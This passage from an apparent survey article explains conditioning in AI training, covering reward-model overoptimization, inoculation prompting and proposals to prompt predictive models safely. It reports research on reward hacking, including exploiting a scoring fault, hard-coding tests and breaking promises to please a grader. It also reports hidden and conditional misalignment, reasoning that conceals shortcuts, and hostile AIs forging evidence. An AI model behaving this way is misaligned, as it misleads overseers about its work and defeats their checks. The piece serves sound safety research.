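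Part of this mistake is the luck problem again, since hearts sometimes win by chance. A model that correctly predicted its own later moves, but was still conditioned on winning, would compare a success rate of 1 for diamonds with ½ for hearts, and play a diamond first with probability 2/3. Luck lowers the probability of playing a diamond first from 1 to 2/3, and incoherence lowers it from 2/3 to 1/3. Chance affects only the payoff after a heart, but without it the incoherence would be harmless, because if every sequence of cards either always won or always lost, the model would win every time, whichever card it favoured.

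*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) refined the definition to separate coherence from doing as well as possible. The conditioned policy chooses actions that would lead to success if the old policy made the later choices, whereas a coherent policy accounts for making those choices itself. In the paper's example, a mountain race has a fast ridge path, where one wrong turn leads into a chasm, and a slow forest path that succeeds three times in four. The conditioned policy takes the ridge only 40% of the time because the old policy might make the wrong turn, although the conditioned policy never would.

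Retraining the card-playing model on its own winning games gradually corrects the mistake. The model now wins every game that starts with a diamond and half of those that start with a heart, so each round of retraining doubles the odds that a game starts with a diamond.

| Policy | Plays a diamond first | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Retrained once | 1/2 | 3/4 |
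| Retrained twice | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Retrained three times | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues tried this with a decision transformer trained on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They conditioned it on winning, had it play against random opponents, and retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. With a win worth 1 and a draw ½, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then 0.83. Its score when moving second rose from 0.62 to 0.68, even though it had moved first in all the new games.

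The scores fit the theory but don't confirm that incoherence was the cause, because learning from recent games could help for other reasons. For the player moving first, measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the theory, which guarantees only that incoherence eventually disappears.

### Do language models expect to fail?

Language models learn from writers of very mixed ability, so they might also avoid plans that a typical writer would fail to complete. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They asked models to look up a number at each turn and add it to a running total, and replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect with an error-free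 history but still did worse after errors. We would expect this if models infer their own ability from their earlier answers and then perform at that level.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models aim for success instead of continuing the pattern, which would fit the theory. But the models also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. This could also explain the result, since removing the history helped the other models, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

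Language models can also be badly wrong about their own abilities. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models how long they would take to complete various tasks. The typical estimate was about six times too long for GPT-5 and nearly four times too long for GPT-4o, apparently because the models gave times suited to people. Two smaller models tended to underestimate.

Neither study tests whether a model rejects a good first step because it predicts that it will make mistakes in later steps. A direct test would need a plan that the model can finish but most writers of its training text could not. Karwowski and Douglas call the connection between this kind of conditioning and the reinforcement learning of language models an open problem.

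### When conditioning becomes optimization

A single round of conditioning only reweights old behaviour, and in the card game it makes the best first card less likely. But Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated rounds converge on an optimal policy under conditions much like Brun and Sun's. Karwowski and Douglas add that, in a deterministic environment, further rounds have the same effect as lowering the temperature, which makes a policy favour high rewards more strongly.

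"Optimal" here means only that the policy makes the conditioning event as likely as possible. Suppose the card game lasts ten rounds, and ten diamonds in a row trigger a fault in the scoring program that always records a win. A player who starts with a heart still wins half the time without the fault, and every other sequence that starts with a diamond loses. A random player who starts with a diamond triggers the fault only one time in 512, so a model conditioned on winning starts with a diamond in just one game out of 257. At that rate, its owners would probably never notice the fault.

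But once the model has started with a diamond, it plays the other nine without a mistake. Each round of retraining then doubles the odds of a diamond start. The model exploits the fault in half its games after eight rounds, and in 99.6% of them after 16. Its recorded success rate rises from about 50% to almost 100%, while its honest win rate falls from about 50% to 0.2%. At first, incoherence partly protected against exploits that take many precise steps, because the players in the records seldom completed them. Retraining removes that protection for the same reason it improves honest play.

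Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers could deliberately preserve these weaknesses by choosing training data that leaves a powerful model mistaken about what it can control or which long plans it could carry out. That might work for a model that people never retrain on its own results, but developers have good reasons to retrain. For example, *Aviary* (2024) trained language agents on scientific tasks by repeatedly sampling their attempts, filtering them and fine-tuning on the ones that passed. One of its models couldn't complete any tasks at first, so the team had to give it examples of success first. It could then learn from its own successes, including any that passed only because of a fault in the filter.

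## Conditioning on a measured score, from 2022

A filter like Aviary's scores attempts, for example by the number of tests passed or another network's rating, and keeps those that score well, because it can't check directly whether an attempt succeeded. The conditioning event is then a high score, so the result depends on how much real value a high score implies.

The simplest model treats the score as the true value V plus an independent error X. Suppose both are standard normal, meaning bell-shaped with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If a response scores t and its value is v, its error must be t − v. The likelihood of each v is therefore proportional to

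e^(−v²/2) · e^(−(t − v)²/2) = e^(−(v − t/2)²) · e^(−t²/4).

Only the factor with v in it matters, and it is symmetrical around t/2, so the expected value is t/2. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula, which for averages of zero and normal errors is

E[V | V + X = t] = t · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If the error has a variance of 9, a score of t implies an expected value of only t/10, so a response that scores 10 is worth 1 on average, not 5. A higher score still implies a higher expected value.

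### Errors with heavy tails

That can stop being true if very large errors are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that, under certain conditions, the expected value falls back to the ordinary average as the required score rises:

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

Their Theorem 5 assumes that V and X are independent and that V has a finite average. It also requires X to be "subexponential", which means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a high threshold about twice as often as one error does. A huge sum therefore nearly always comes from one huge error. Finally, high values must be much rarer than high errors. Specifically, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) must approach zero as t grows, for some power p above 1.

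The table compares two kinds of error, with V standard normal in both cases. One error is also standard normal. The other is always at least 1 and exceeds any x > 1 with probability 1/x³.

| Score required | Average value, normal error | Average value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| At least 3 | 1.75 | 1.28 |
| At least 5 | 2.68 | 0.77 |
| At least 10 | 5.10 | 0.31 |
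| At least 100 | 50.0 | 0.03 |

The heavy-tailed error has the smaller variance (0.75, compared with 1), so a scorer can be fairly accurate on typical responses and still be useless for picking out extreme ones.

The proof writes the conditional average as a weighted average of v, in which each v has its usual density times P(X > t − v), the chance that the error makes up the rest of the score. It then splits the possible values into four regions, using a boundary h that grows much more slowly than t:

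- Below −h, the value is unusually bad and the error has to be even larger than t. Both are rare, so this region adds almost nothing.
- Between −h and h, the error has to supply nearly the whole score. Its tail is so flat there that P(X > t − v) is almost the same for every v, and V keeps its usual distribution.
- Between h and t − h, the value and the error both have to be fairly large, which is much less likely than one huge error.
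- Above t − h, the value supplies nearly the whole score, which is also much less likely, because V has the lighter tail.

Nearly all the cases with a very high score therefore come from the region between −h and h, where the average of V is about the same as before.

Kwa and colleagues also proved a reassuring counterpart. If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) shrinks to zero as t grows, and V has no upper limit, then the expected value of V grows without bound as the threshold rises. Normally distributed errors meet the condition on X.

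Both theorems need the value and the error to be independent, and it isn't enough for the error to average zero at every value. In one of the paper's examples, V is standard normal and the scorer makes no mistakes about responses worth more than 1 or less than −1. For the mediocre responses in between, the error is normal with a variance of 4. At high scores nearly every response is a mediocre one with a lucky error, so the expected value can't keep rising. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1, because among mediocre responses the better ones need slightly less luck.)

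### Best of n, and a penalty for straying

The easiest way to get high-scoring text from a language model is to sample n responses and keep the one with the highest score. Given its score, that response is distributed like any other response from the model with the same score, so the formulas above apply to it. If value and error are both standard normal, the highest-scoring of 16 responses has an average score of 2.5 and an average value of 1.25. If the error variance is instead 9, the average score rises to 5.6 and the average value falls to 0.56.

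Reinforcement learning from human feedback changes the model itself. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to get high scores from it. Without a constraint, the optimal model would always give the highest-scoring answer. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new model π from the original model π₀, which is the average of log(π(x) / π₀(x)) over the new model's responses x.

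Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best policy under this objective is

π(x) = π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

where r is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is Bayes' rule with the original model as the starting belief. Imagine that somebody stamps each response "good" with a probability proportional to e^(r(x)/β). The formula gives the original model's responses conditional on the stamp. It is the same imaginary label as in control as inference, but without the false optimism about luck, since a model writing text has no random environment to misjudge. A filter that throws away unacceptable responses and samples again is simpler still, because it is exactly the original model conditional on passing.

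In the normal example, setting β to 1 raises the average score from 0 to 2 and the average value from 0 to 1, so half the gain in score is again error. The KL divergence is 1. Halving β doubles both gains but quadruples the divergence.

A limit on the KL divergence also does little to restrain heavy-tailed errors. With the 1/x³ error from the table, one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. Suppose a policy finds such responses, gives one of them once in every thousand responses, and otherwise behaves normally. Its average score rises by about 1.5 and its average value doesn't change, but the divergence is only about 0.013. If the error were standard normal, the same divergence could raise its average by at most 0.16. Rarer and larger errors give the same gain for a smaller divergence, and Kwa and colleagues prove that this works for any heavy-tailed score.

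They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with mostly reassuring results. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed. An automated search found higher-scoring texts, but these were so improbable that using them 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of about 13 and a gain in average score of about 0.02. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out rare, enormous errors.

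### True scores that rise and then fall

Gao and colleagues had already measured what happens in practice, using models from the GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against a small model's score, the proxy score, and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true one.

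As optimization increased, the true score rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true score fitted

d(α − βd) for best of n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are now constants that depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models held up better, and so did those with more training data, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no benefit. A KL penalty acted like stopping early. It didn't improve the true score available at a given divergence.

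Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because they would make the true score rise more slowly but never drop. Gao and colleagues suspected that optimization was producing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model might keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helped. Kwa and colleagues later reached a compatible conclusion. Since the reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, they thought the most likely explanation was that errors and values were not independent, so that answers with large errors tended to be bad.

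Later work has treated the rise and fall as one possibility among several. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives four possible shapes for the true score: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that an inaccurate score does no harm if every score is too high by the same amount, because the ranking is still correct and the best of n is still the best. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the kinds of answers that optimization selects.

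*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies that idea by lowering the scores of unusual responses. A second network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical text, and a response counts as unusual if the network reproduces its features poorly. In the paper's tests, the responses chosen by ordinary best-of-n improved and then got worse as n grew, while those chosen by the cautious version kept improving. The method may also penalize excellent answers that happen to be unusual.

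Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled a gap that Gao and colleagues had left, which was how far people can safely optimize with a given amount of preference data. In their model, values are normal with standard deviation σ, people make M comparisons, and a fraction p of all possible responses is relevant to any one prompt. If the KL divergence is at most K, the average gain in true value can't exceed

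σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Increasing K past the logarithm therefore can't raise this limit and may do harm. Extra data raises the limit very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data part of the limit by only 37%.

Their experiments covered that same range, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best true score from up to 8,192 samples per prompt closely followed the square root of log M, but for the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about equally well. Both studies used a model as the judge, so neither measures the further gap between that judge and what people want.

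### Asking for the good label

Developers can also put the score into the training text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained language models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and a program put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The models learned to predict the markers along with the text. After training, the team prompted each model with the "good" marker. This method is much like a decision transformer with only two possible returns.

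For offensive language, the average toxicity score of the models' text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with labels. The labels worked better when they were used from the start of training. In a test on leaking personal information, the average score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 when they were added halfway through training, and 0.0023 when they were added for the last tenth.

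Deleting the bad text also reduced bad output, but in two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method did. A model trained on labelled text can still learn facts and grammar from an offensive sentence. On a programming test, however, the model trained on labelled text did worse than both an ordinary model and one trained with the bad text deleted.

The same scorer labelled the training text and judged the results, so the study measured only what the scorer could detect. Suppose 1% of sentences are offensive, and the scorer marks 10% of the offensive sentences and 99% of the rest as good. About 0.1% of the sentences marked good are then offensive. That is a tenfold improvement, but the scorer misses all the offensive sentences that remain. Unlike reinforcement learning, this training does not reward the model for finding more of them, which is an advantage, but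 people may still search for them. Korbak and colleagues had another language model write prompts intended to provoke bad output. The models trained on labelled text were much more robust than ordinary ones on toxicity and personal information, but the prompts were still getting more effective after ten rounds.

### Labelling the bad behaviour and then leaving the label off

Inoculation prompting, which two teams described in October 2025, uses the opposite label. If useful training examples also show a bad trait, developers can add to each one an instruction to show that trait, train the model, and leave the instruction out when people use the model.

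In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to maths questions, written in capital letters. The model would normally pick up both habits. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. The model used Spanish about 60% of the time when trained without the instruction, but reliably used French when only the Spanish examples included it.

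A more serious use is to reduce emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues found that telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment, though the model still wrote insecure code as it had been trained to. A similar-looking prompt that didn't mention the fault had no such effect. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment in three models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

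Tan and colleagues think the method works because the prompt makes the trait less surprising. Suppose a model gives the trait a 1% probability without the prompt and 90% with it. In standard training, the push towards an answer is proportional to one minus the answer's probability, so the prompt reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.10. Training then puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. In support of this, a prompt that relied on an invented fact worked only after the team had taught the model the fact.

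Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on code that cheated its tests, false patterns in restaurant reviews, excessive agreement with users, and toxic replies. In the coding task, every training example hard-coded the answer to a visible test, yet with two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model solved more problems properly than it had before training. Prompts that brought out the bad behaviour more strongly before training generally protected against it better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, no prompt brought out the behaviour, so this could not help choose among them. Small changes in wording can also weaken the method. Replacing "behave" with "respond" in a prompt that told the model to behave as if the user's solution were correct made the prompt much less effective.

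### What the missing prompt hides

Inoculation leaves the trait attached to the prompt, so the prompt can bring it back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) tested this by training models on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used the same formatting as the 90 examples. The team inoculated ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Inoculation failed for one model, but most of the other nine almost never claimed to be Hitler without the prompt. With the prompt, the nine did so nearly 100% of the time.

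Asking for a trait produces it, as expected. More worryingly, the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the trait back in a substantial share of answers. Results varied widely. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so 90% of the time. In a separate test, models inoculated against the effects of insecure code misbehaved when told to be honest or truth-seeking, although the original model did not misbehave under the same instructions.

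With the inoculation prompt present, GPT-4.1 still gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own false trivia answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning for its production models, where the training answers presumably also come from the model itself.

Diluting the bad data can hide misalignment in the same way. When 90% of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code and the rest were harmless chat, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in a standard test. The rate was 25% when the prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. A standard test without such cues measures

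P(bad answer | no cue),

so the model can pass because its bad answers fall outside the condition. No model has to scheme for this to happen, since ordinary training is enough to sort the behaviour by context.

Some of inoculation prompting's apparent success may have little to do with explaining the trait. According to *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, any fixed prompt used throughout training can make what the model learns conditional on that prompt, including skills developers want to keep. Varying the wording reduces this effect, but the post reports that it often makes inoculation much worse at suppressing bad traits.

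Other follow-ups in 2026 found more limits. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* notes that a model must correct false claims, not just stop agreeing with them, and finds that inoculated models rarely do so. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which proposes an alternative to prompts, found that prompts asking for bad medical advice or general malice often failed to elicit that behavior, perhaps because the models refused. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word instead of an ordinary instruction, at an earlier stage of training. Every prompt that contained the word increased misalignment, and prompts that negated it often did too.

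Developers may be able to predict which prompts will bring a trait back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings the trait back more strongly when it puts the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produces. Similarity between internal states predicted the effect better than similarity in wording did.

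### When training weakens the evidence

In all these methods, somebody decides what counts as a sign of good or bad behaviour, and training can change what that sign means. Suppose developers penalize a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, or by taking just as many without mentioning them.

This objective is a penalty rather than a conditional average, because training takes points off without dropping any cases from the count. The conditioning comes from people who read the reasoning and treat a clean record as evidence of honest work. Suppose the model at first takes shortcuts in 100 of 1,000 tasks and mentions 90 of them in its reasoning. Of the 910 tasks with clean reasoning, 10 involve a shortcut, or about 1%. If the penalty teaches the model to mention only 40 of the 100, there are more clean records,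 but 60 of the 960 involve a shortcut, or about 6%, so each clean record is weaker evidence of honest work.

A good grade can also become weaker evidence if a model behaves well only because it thinks the grader wants it to. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

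A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided with the grader more on style, while their responses to conflicts between other parties changed little. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points after training that rewarded cheating.

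The comparison between copies is good evidence that beliefs about the grader affected behaviour, because the two copies differed only in which documents they had read. The size of the effect is less certain, because the trend varied between tests and both sets of documents made the earlier version break fewer promises than before, probably by mentioning honesty so often. As with Dai's two oracles, ordinary training can't distinguish a model that follows the grader from one that follows the developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

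## Prompting language models to predict hypothetical worlds, from 2022

A language model's prompt is also a condition. A model trained only to predict text continues a document in the ways documents with that opening usually continue. The quality labels in the last section conditioned a model on a single marker. From 2022, several AI safety researchers considered what people could get from a much stronger predictor by giving it evidence of a whole situation. For example, the prompt might be the title page of a report by careful people who have spent years on AI safety research, and the model would write the report.

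Much of the vocabulary comes from *Simulators* (2022), an essay published by the AI safety company Conjecture. It compares a language model to the laws of physics, which apply equally to rocks and to people with opposite goals. A model can likewise write convincing lines for a smuggler or a customs officer without having the goals of either. The essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis" is that a predictor can simulate agents with any goal, and with any level of skill up to the model's own limit. The essay also quotes a short 2019 post by Gurkenglas, who suggested that a successor to GPT-2 able to pass for a person in conversation could also stand in for a team of AI safety researchers.

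In *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, Arun Jose (2022) explains why prompting a language model to predict a hypothetical world might be safer than giving the same request to an optimizer. A predictor ranks outcomes by how likely they are, not by how well they satisfy the request. If the prompt implies that somebody has a lot of paperclips, the most likely explanation is that the person bought them in a shop.

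### Conditioning on what a camera shows

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) give the fullest version of the proposal in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They start with a system that learns to predict the footage from a security camera in a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the footage looks the same as if the diamond were still there. An accurate prediction of the footage therefore doesn't reveal whether the diamond is safe.

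A language model's "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training text. People write things, websites publish them, and a program collects and filters the pages. The model learns to predict the output of this process, and users can condition only on possible outputs. Hubinger and colleagues call such a condition an observation conditional. For example, a user can condition on a newspaper reporting that the diamond is safe, but not on the diamond being safe.

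To continue the text well, the model still has to infer the circumstances that produced it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of somebody discovering buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow. The discovery implies that the treasure was already there yesterday, though finding it didn't cause it to be there.

The user of a language model intervenes by setting the prompt, but the proposal relies on the model treating the prompt as an observation. The proposal deliberately uses the kind of inference that misled the imitators at the slot machines.

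The model's inferences also depend on the information it already has. Suppose a user writes in the prompt that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about Hubinger might infer that he moved home to be near family. A model with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there was an earthquake. It would then generate text from a world where a disaster had happened, even if the user only wanted to read about a house move.

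Hubinger and colleagues tried conditioning GPT-3.5 on a simple observation. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it replied that there was no single solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report" before the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, it wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. The second prompt made the text more confident, but an article that claims to solve a problem may not solve it. The addition also didn't seem to work on an earlier model that hadn't been fine-tuned, which should have been closer to a pure predictor.

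### Why predict people?

Hubinger and colleagues think a predictor would be safer to train than an agent, mainly because prediction is a simple goal. Any very capable system needs a detailed model of the world. Once it has one, specifying "predict the next piece of text" takes little extra information, much less than specifying "satisfy human preferences", which also requires the system to represent what people really prefer. Training for human preferences might therefore produce an agent with a simpler goal of its own, which behaves well only to get through training. This is less likely with a predictor, because its intended goal is already about as simple as any alternative.

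Ordinary text prediction grades each prediction separately, so it doesn't directly reward long-term planning. But people plan, and a model that predicts them well needs some way to work out long-term plans. Hubinger and colleagues warn that further training could lead the model to use that ability to pursue its own goals.

The paper also describes text by people, even unusual people, as fairly safe to read. Besides imitating particular researchers, a good predictor could predict the writing of researchers who would exist only under some condition. Those researchers would need to find a solution but not carry it out. In one example, the prompt describes a world after a nuclear war in which some safety researchers have survived and kept working. These researchers may have no use for their results, but people in the real world could read and act on them.

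More modest prompts might help too. A model could predict what one researcher would write after a good night's sleep and in a good mood. Hubinger and colleagues think that predicting the researcher's work over many such days could be very useful for suggesting experiments or criticizing arguments.

### When excellent work implies an AI author

Asking for better work changes who is likely to have written it. Take an invented collection of 100,000 texts, of which 1% are by AI. Suppose that 20% of the AI texts are excellent, but only 0.1% of the human ones. That gives 200 excellent texts by AI and 99 by people, so the probability that an excellent text is by AI is

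P(AI | excellent) = 200 / (200 + 99) ≈ 67%.

A user who asks for an excellent text, expecting the work of a human expert, will usually get a prediction of what an AI would write. If AI's share of the texts rises to 10%, the probability of this rises to about 96%. A stricter standard of excellence can also raise the probability. If 10% of AI texts meet the standard but only one human text in 100,000 does, the probability is 99% even with the original 1% share.

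Hubinger and colleagues expect both changes as AI improves. They compare this to finding the record of an exceptionally strong chess game. The players would almost certainly have been people in 1990 and computers by 2022.

They also found a possible sign of this in GPT-3.5. After the model wrote an article on the future of AI, they asked it to complete the sentence "This article was written by", and it answered "an AI writer". When the sentence came straight after the title, the model answered "Sophia". The model may have detected signs of AI authorship in its own text, but ending an article with such a sentence may also be typical of articles written by AI. Fine-tuning could also have made the answer more likely.

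Not every AI author would be dangerous, but Hubinger and colleagues worry that the most likely author of a very impressive text might be an AI that wants to manipulate its readers. If a prompt describes a complete solution to AI safety that appeared within a year, a model might assign a higher probability to a hostile AI having faked the solution than to people having found one so quickly. This could happen even if no such AI wrote any of the training text, because the model can infer what one might write. The model also needn't be superintelligent to be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it would be unwise to trust a human researcher who was doing their best to act exactly as a hostile superintelligence would.

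This could make the method useless when people most need it. If hostile AIs are unlikely to arise, predicting the future is fairly safe, but people also need less help. If such AIs are likely, the model is likely to predict text written by them.

### Unlikely prompts and forged evidence

An AI that already controlled the world could fake almost any observation, so making the prompt more specific doesn't rule it out. Let q be the probability that the model gives to such an AI already existing, and p the probability of the prompt's evidence if there isn't one. If the AI would certainly fake that evidence, then

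P(hostile AI | evidence) = q / (q + (1 − q)p).

This is about one half when p equals q, and it approaches 1 as the evidence becomes less likely. Prompting a model is therefore unsafe if it gives such an AI a one-in-1,000 chance and the prompt would otherwise have a one-in-a-million chance. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is less strict if the AI wouldn't know which evidence to fake, or wouldn't bother.

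Users might try to get around this by asking for a little research at a time and putting each answer into the next prompt. But ten years of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over ten years, so each step makes the prompt stranger, until a powerful AI is the best explanation for it.

Running many short predictions in parallel avoids that problem, but each one could come from a hostile AI. If each has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of 100 does is 63%. The total risk would be lower if the individual risks were correlated. For example, the model might already assign a probability near 0 or 1 to hostile AIs arising, even though its users are uncertain. Then either all the predictions are safe or none are, so requesting more adds little risk.

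### Choosing a safer world

One defence is to describe a world with less AI. The prompt might include news that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make advanced chips, or that computing has become very expensive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives a 0.1% chance that a hostile AI already exists and a 20% chance that one will otherwise arise within ten years. A user who asks for research from ten years ahead then faces a risk of about 20% that the predicted world contains a hostile AI.

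Putting news of a disaster with a 1% chance in the prompt might cut the risk of a new hostile AI from 20% to 1%. But an existing hostile AI could have faked the news, so the chance that one already exists rises from 0.1% to about 9%. The total risk is then about 10%, half of what it was. If the disaster had only a 0.1% chance, the total would be at least 50%, even if the disaster made a new AI impossible. News of a mild disaster therefore lowers the total risk, but news of a very unlikely one raises it, even before the prompt mentions any excellent research.

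The model's own probabilities matter here, and they may differ from the user's. A user might consider a nuclear war fairly likely while the model, with a better understanding of international politics, assigns it a probability near zero. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking the model for its probabilities first, though they expect this to be harder for alternative versions of the present than for future events.

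Authenticated sources have a similar drawback. A title such as "The Definitive Alignment Textbook" could belong to a real book or an April Fools' joke. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding observations such as technical reviews, news reports and cryptographically signed endorsements from experts. The invented figures below illustrate the effect one signed endorsement might have.

| Source of the text | Probability before | Chance of such an endorsement | Probability after |
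|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction or a joke | 99.0% | 0.1% | 34% |
| Real work by people | 0.9% | 10% | 31% |
| Forgery by a hostile AI | 0.1% | 100% | 35% |

The endorsement makes real work much more likely, because it rules out most of the jokes. But it raises the chance of a forgery even more, since a sufficiently capable AI could always arrange an endorsement.

Developers could also attach the true date and web address to every training text, then prompt the model with the address of a reliable website and a future date. This works only if the labels in the training data are always genuine. It also requires the model to predict real future text, but GPT-3.5 seemed to treat text with a future date as fiction. One version often classified newspaper articles dated after 2022 as inauthentic but accepted the same articles with earlier dates. The pattern was erratic, and the model could reject an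 article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. It also missed obvious clues, accepting a report of snow in New York in July.

A strong model might instead detect that the text is a prompt. Users can't forge text from the future if it ought to contain something much easier to check than to make, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that mathematicians chose as a code-breaking challenge. A model that detects a prompt might predict how its user would have continued typing, or treat the text as its own earlier output. In the second case, almost any continuation would count as a correct prediction. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that users could hide every clue, and would prefer a model that detects a prompt but still predicts what would follow if the text were real.

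A hypothetical world set in the past is less likely to contain powerful AI than one set in the future. A model trained only on old data would give a lower probability to powerful AI already existing, but it would have less data to learn from. A model trained on newer data can receive a prompt about a nuclear war in 2020, but its training data shows that no such war happened, so it might continue the text as fiction or infer that somebody has tampered with the records.

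Removing AI text from the training data might teach a model that its camera never records AI text. This could fail if even a little AI text got through, because the rule "never predict AI text" would no longer fit the data. A hostile AI could also persuade people to write what it wanted. The user could instead describe a world that builds its AI safely, but would then have to know what a safe method looks like. Hubinger and colleagues still consider this a useful backup, because any AI the model predicts is then more likely to be well behaved.

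The simplest defence is to ask for less. Hubinger and colleagues suggest trying increasingly ambitious prompts and stopping when the answers no longer improve, because going further only adds risk. Decision transformers could make this easier because people can choose the exact score to request, but they also make it easy to request a score far above any in the data.

### Predictions about predictors, and simulated worlds

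A predicted world may contain people who read the model's predictions, so those predictions can be self-confirming, as in the oracle designs. Training on old text teaches the model neither to account for this influence nor to ignore it, because its predictions never affected that text. Whether it accounts for the influence depends on how it generalizes.

The prompt could specify that nobody reads the prediction. But people seldom ignore a powerful predictor, so this condition might suggest that a hostile AI has taken over. The condition would be more believable if people had promised to ignore the prediction whenever a random number came out a certain way, as with an erasure. Even then, other AIs might predict what the model would have said and pass it on. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the prompt probably has to describe a world with no powerful AI at all, which is stricter than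 requiring no hostile AI.

A model might also infer that its data come from a simulation, which Hubinger and colleagues call anthropic capture. A future AI could run many simulations of the model and change what happens in them to influence the model's real-world predictions. The model's output might then follow whatever it expected the AI to do next in the simulation.

Whether this can happen depends on how the model represents its camera. If it predicts only what a particular physical process would collect from particular websites, a simulated copy of that process doesn't affect its predictions. If it considers every process that could have produced its data, those processes include simulations. The second approach may be simpler for a network to learn, because it doesn't require a fixed description of the real camera. This weakens the argument that prediction is an especially simple goal,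 since the safe kind needs that extra information.

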